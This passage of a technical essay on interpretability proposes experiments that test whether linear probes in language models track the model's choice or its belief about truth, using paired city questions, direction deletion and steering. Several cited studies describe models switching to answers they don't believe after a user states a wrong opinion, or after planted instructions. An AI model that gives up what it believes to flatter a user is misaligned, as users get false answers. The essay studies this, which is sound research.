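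Other results are consistent with a mixture. Gilg and colleagues say that the preference vector isn't unique. After they removed it, the next direction they found predicted the preferences of various personas nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The vectors also differ between layers, and the main steering experiment used one from layer 23, while the paper's main probe reads layer 32. The vector that controls Gemma's choices may therefore differ slightly from the one that separates true from false, and only the second would need to contain a truth signal.

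None of the three explanations fits all the results neatly. A preference for honesty is the simplest explanation of Gemma's results, but a similar pattern can appear without Gemma's activations, as it does with the encoder. The evidence for a general "good" direction comes largely from other experiments, mostly with other models. A mixture is hard to rule out until someone compares the probe's scores before and after removing a known truth direction.

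Under all three explanations, removing correct answers from the training data was not enough to produce a direction unaffected by truth. When neither task is the right one, a probe needs more than a signal for the correct option to predict the choice. But the direction it finds can still depend on truth, and researchers can detect this only by testing it on true and false statements.

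## Testing whether a probe reads choice or truth

A probe's score on one dataset can't show whether it reads choice or truth. On quiz questions, the model tends to choose the answer it takes to be true, and even a probe trained on choices without a right answer can respond to truth, as the preference vector does. To separate the two, a researcher can train one probe on questions with a right answer and another on questions without one, then test both on data where the model chooses answers it takes to be false.

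### Building the experiment

The first step is to make the two kinds of question as similar as possible. "Which city has more people, Naples or Oslo?" has a right answer, and "Which city do you prefer, Naples or Oslo?" offers the same options without one. The researcher should select pairs so that the model prefers the larger city in only half of them. Otherwise, a probe trained on the preferences could succeed by detecting size. The rest of the prompt should stay fixed, because Blumer and colleagues found that seemingly unimportant changes to a question can radically change which options a model prefers.

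The model answers with a letter, and every pair of cities appears in both orders. The probes read the residual-stream vector at the line break after each city, where *When Models Decide and When They Bind* found a score for individual options. The researcher trains the truth probe to give a high score to the correct city on the factual question, and the choice probe to give a high score to the city the model picks on the preference question. The researcher then tests each probe on new pairs by checking which city it scores higher.

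The vector after the first city can't reflect the second, so these probes can learn how the model rates each city but not the outcome of a contest like rock-paper-scissors, which depends on both moves. Another pair of probes could read the last token before the answer, after the model has read both cities, but these may detect only the letter the model is about to write.

Both probes then take three tests, and guessing gives 50% on each.

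- **True and false statements.** The score is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, in which the probe rates the true one higher.
- **Quiz items where belief and choice differ.** The score is the share in which the probe rates the chosen option above the correct one. A probe that follows choice scores near 100%, and one that follows truth scores near 0%.
- **New answer-free questions.** These use unfamiliar cities and another subject, such as jokes. The score is the share in which the probe rates the chosen option higher.

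Chen and colleagues offer a way to find items for the second test. They kept only questions from a science quiz that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly after the user stated a wrong opinion. In their example, the model switched from helium to hydrogen. They excluded subjects such as mathematics, where the model has to work through several steps instead of recalling a fact.

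In these items, the model chose the option the user favours, so a probe that only detects the user's opinion would also score near 100%. The questions on which the model resisted the user can identify such a probe, because only it would rate the user's option higher. The user's opinion may also have changed what the model believes. Repeating the test with a harm cue, which contains no evidence about the answer, would make that explanation less likely.

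The table shows what each account of choosing predicts if each probe has found the signal it is named after. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Probe | Test | Direct readout | Shared selector | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True and false statements | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Truth | Quiz items where belief and choice differ | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Truth | New answer-free questions | 85% | 50% | 50% |
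| Choice | True and false statements | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Choice | Quiz items where belief and choice differ | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Choice | New answer-free questions | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The strictest form of direct readout predicts that models have no consistent preferences between cities, but they do. The table therefore uses the broader form, in which the model answers both kinds of question using a single score for how good an answer is. A user's opinion would then change the answer only by changing that score, so both probes should follow the choice.

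The predictions for a shared selector and for separate mechanisms differ in only one row, which tests the choice probe on quiz items where the model picks an answer it doesn't believe. The first row checks the truth probe. If that probe had learned the selector's output, which matches the correct answer on most quiz questions, it would score near 50% on statements and near 90% on the conflicting quiz items.

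A low score on statements can have other causes, though. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later ones for reasoning tasks, so the researcher should compare several layers. It also reports that a simple instruction to judge correctness can change how well a probe generalises. Some transfer is reasonable to expect, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on statements also work on multiple-choice questions, generally better when the prompt lists the possible answers.

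Truth scores on questions without a right answer also need care, because an ordinary truth probe has only two classes, true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a claim can be neither for a model. It counts a claim as true if the model's knowledge gives it a probability above some threshold, and as neither if the claim and its negation both fall short. The paper uses "neither" for claims the model has too little support for, not for matters of taste, but an ordinary probe has no class for either kind. It might give Naples a truth score of 0.7 on the preference question. That score means little if Oslo also gets 0.7, so the test compares the two options.

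### Removing a truth direction

If the choice probe turns out to separate true from false statements, the researcher can delete the truth direction from all the activations, retrain the choice probe and repeat the tests. For a truth direction t scaled to length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h · t)t.

The product h · t measures how far the activation h extends along t, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. With t = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so

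h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new vector has no component along t, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If the retrained probe still predicts choices but no longer separates true statements from false ones, its success doesn't depend on that truth signal.

The method can fail because choice and truth overlap. Suppose the model's choice signal lies along (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. The deletion then lowers the choice score of (2, 1) from 2 to 0.8. It changes the score of (0.5, 1) from 0.5 to −0.16, which corresponds to the other option. So if the retrained probe predicts choices less well, the original probe may have relied on truth, or the deletion may have damaged a choice signal that lies partly along t. A useful control is to delete random directions that have the same cosine similarity with the choice probe's weights as t does. If deleting these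 reduces performance as much, the drop is weak evidence that the original probe relied on truth.

Deleting a truth direction can also leave some information about truth in place. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that truth occupies two dimensions and that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports further directions, at right angles to the main truth direction, that also reliably steer a model's true-or-false answers. If true statements sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), deleting the first coordinate leaves the second, which still separates them perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point to erasure methods that remove several directions, or the whole subspace that linear classifiers use. But the more a researcher removes, the more likely they are to remove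 part of the choice signal too.

The result also depends on which truth direction the researcher deletes. For this test, the difference between the class averages is a better choice than the direction of the best classifier. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the averages differ by one unit along the first axis, but the best classifier points along (1, −0.8). Deleting the classifier's direction leaves the averages 0.62 units apart. Deleting the difference between the averages makes them equal, so a logistic probe can't learn to tell the classes apart.

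### When the format gives the answer away

High probe accuracy can come entirely from how researchers assemble their data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently (abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some observations). They used 250 tasks of each type, and took each type from a different benchmark. At layer 32, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

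A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because each mode came from its own benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations that was predictable from the benchmark, the number of options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The paper concludes that the separation was entirely due to format, but this test can't establish that. As Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, removing everything tied to the benchmark would also remove any real signal for the mode of reasoning. The result does show that the original 100% was not evidence of separate reasoning modes. Steering gave little evidence of them either. Pushing activations from one mode towards another corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286), but the test covered at most 15 tasks.

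A probe trained to tell factual questions from questions of taste would have this problem. The cross-test is less prone to it because it compares two options with the same format in the same prompt. But a change of format can still make a probe fail on a new dataset. If the choice probe was trained on city names and the quiz asked about chemistry, a score of 50% could result from the change in vocabulary rather than from a separate mechanism. Using the same cities for both questions removes much of this difference.

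The statements still differ in format from both kinds of question. The truth probe is a control for this difference because it was also trained on lettered options. If it works on the statements and the choice probe doesn't, format alone is unlikely to explain the choice probe's failure.

### Three controls for paired options

Comparing options in pairs creates further problems. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) studied whether the activations of a small open model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, could be used to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported accuracies of 95.2% and 84.5%, but the corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

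The 95.2% came from a small neural network that compared the activations for the two replies, in a test where the preferred reply always came first. When Kirin reran the test in both orders, the network was right 94.9% of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second, because it had learned to favour the first reply. Kirin now scores each pair in both orders and subtracts one score from the other. Suppose positive scores favour the first reply, and a pair gets 3 with the preferred reply first and 1 with it second. The network picks the first reply both times, but the difference of 2 shows that it leans towards the preferred one. Scored this way, the network was 64.7% accurate.

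The 84.5% came from a linear probe trained on the difference between two replies' activations. Kirin had included every difference twice, once with its sign reversed, and split the rows at random between training and testing. Many test rows were therefore training rows with the sign reversed. A second probe, which judged single replies, had scored 21.75%, well below chance. For about 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to repeat that label. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split removed both effects.

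The third error made the probe's accuracy look too low. Kirin's second version had cut long conversations off at the end, the only place where the two texts in a pair differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and the scoring rule counted them as errors, along with 34 pairs that were already identical. Cutting from the beginning instead and giving half credit for ties raised the probe's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

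All three controls apply to the cross-test, with some changes. Kirin's labels come from people and stay the same when the options are reordered, but a model may pick Naples in one order and Oslo in the other. The researcher should therefore report how well a probe predicts both individual choices and the preference averaged over the two orders. If each city appears in several pairs, splitting by pair isn't enough, because a probe could memorise that the model usually picks Naples, so the test needs cities that never appear in training. Both options must also fit in the text that the model reads.

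Kirin's work also clarifies what a linear probe can show about comparison. Scoring the difference between two activations is the same as scoring each one and subtracting:

w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂.

A linear probe therefore can't show whether the model rates each option separately or represents the comparison itself. Kirin trained two nonlinear networks to find out. The one given both replies together was right on 65.6% of pairs, and the one that scored each reply separately was right on 64.9%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so the question remains open.

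### From reading a choice to changing it

A probe that passes these tests could still be reading something the model doesn't use. To test for a causal effect, the researcher would steer the model towards one city and check whether its answer changes.

The probe's own weights may be a poor direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that probing and steering favour different directions in 59 of 60 combinations. Their best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 when they used the difference between class averages as a probe. But when they steered towards truthful answers, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did, at the same level of side effects.

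The size of the gap depends on the concept. For sentiment, steering with the best probe had 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect of steering with the plain difference. Choice may not behave like either concept. If steering along the choice probe's weights leaves the quiz answers unchanged, the researcher should also try the average difference between chosen and rejected options. The layer may matter too, since *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found that steering worked best at layer 23 of Gemma and prediction at layer 32.

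A steering effect that carries over from questions of taste to questions of fact doesn't by itself show whether a probe reads choice or truth. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained steering vectors in some settings and applied them in others. The size of the effect correlated strongly with how much the test setting responded to its own vector (0.87 across types of cue and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well the transferred vector worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

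A preference vector may change quiz answers partly because those answers are easy to change, and a weak effect could mean that they are hard to change. The researcher should compare the preference vector with one trained on the quiz and with a random one. If the quiz vector changes 60% of answers, a preference vector that changes 50% is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than one that changes 10%, provided that random vectors change few.

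### Does the same mechanism choose facts?

The most serious objection to using questions without a right answer is that a model may use one mechanism to choose between preferences and another to answer factual questions. A probe trained on preference questions could then find a real mechanism of choice that the model doesn't use on quizzes. Cleaner preference questions wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't be factual questions.

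Pandey gives some reason to worry about this. Many of the same attention heads were active when models agreed with opinions and when they agreed with factual errors. Disabling those heads nearly tripled agreement with false beliefs in Gemma-2-2B, but had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. So finding the same heads active in two tasks doesn't establish that they have the same function in both. But agreeing with a user is a different task from choosing between two options, so these results don't settle the question for quizzes.

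Sun and colleagues' experiments with lettered options provide evidence for the other side. The decision heads they found using factual questions also had large effects when models chose the best web page for a search. The table shows how many percentage points restoring one head's output added to the original answer's probability.

| Model | Effect on factual questions | Effect on choosing a page | Rank of the head on pages |
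|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.3 points | 32.2 points | 1st |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36.4 points | 21.2 points | 1st |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7 points | 27.6 points | 2nd |

In Llama, the next-best head for choosing a page restored only 12.2 points. That makes a coincidence unlikely, since the model has 1,024 heads. But choosing the most useful page is a judgement of quality rather than taste. The researchers also found these heads by studying answers that persuasion or planted instructions had changed, and a model's ordinary preference for Naples may depend on other heads.

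One can test this objection directly by learning a choice signal from questions without a right answer and applying it to factual questions. If the signal also tracks choice there, it should predict the model's answer when that answer differs from what the model believes, and steering along it should change the answer. A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, since differences in format, layer or wording can stop a probe from transferring even when the mechanism is the same. This does not hold for a probe that reads the last token before the answer, which would transfer perfectly even if it only detected the letter the model was about to write.

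Lu and colleagues came close to this test when they used the Valence-Assent Axis, which they had derived from value statements, to steer verdicts on facts. But that axis may represent agreement rather than how a model chooses between options.

The preference vector avoids that problem because it comes from choices between tasks. A researcher could apply the same kind of steering to a quiz question about whether Oslo or Naples has more people, adding the vector at the tokens of the wrong city, Oslo, and subtracting it at those of Naples. If the answer switches to Oslo, the researcher could check the truth probe, or ask the model separately whether "Oslo has more people than Naples" is true while still steering at the city names. If the model answers no but still picks Oslo on the quiz, the vector has changed its choice without changing its belief. If it answers yes, the vector may have changed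 the belief first.
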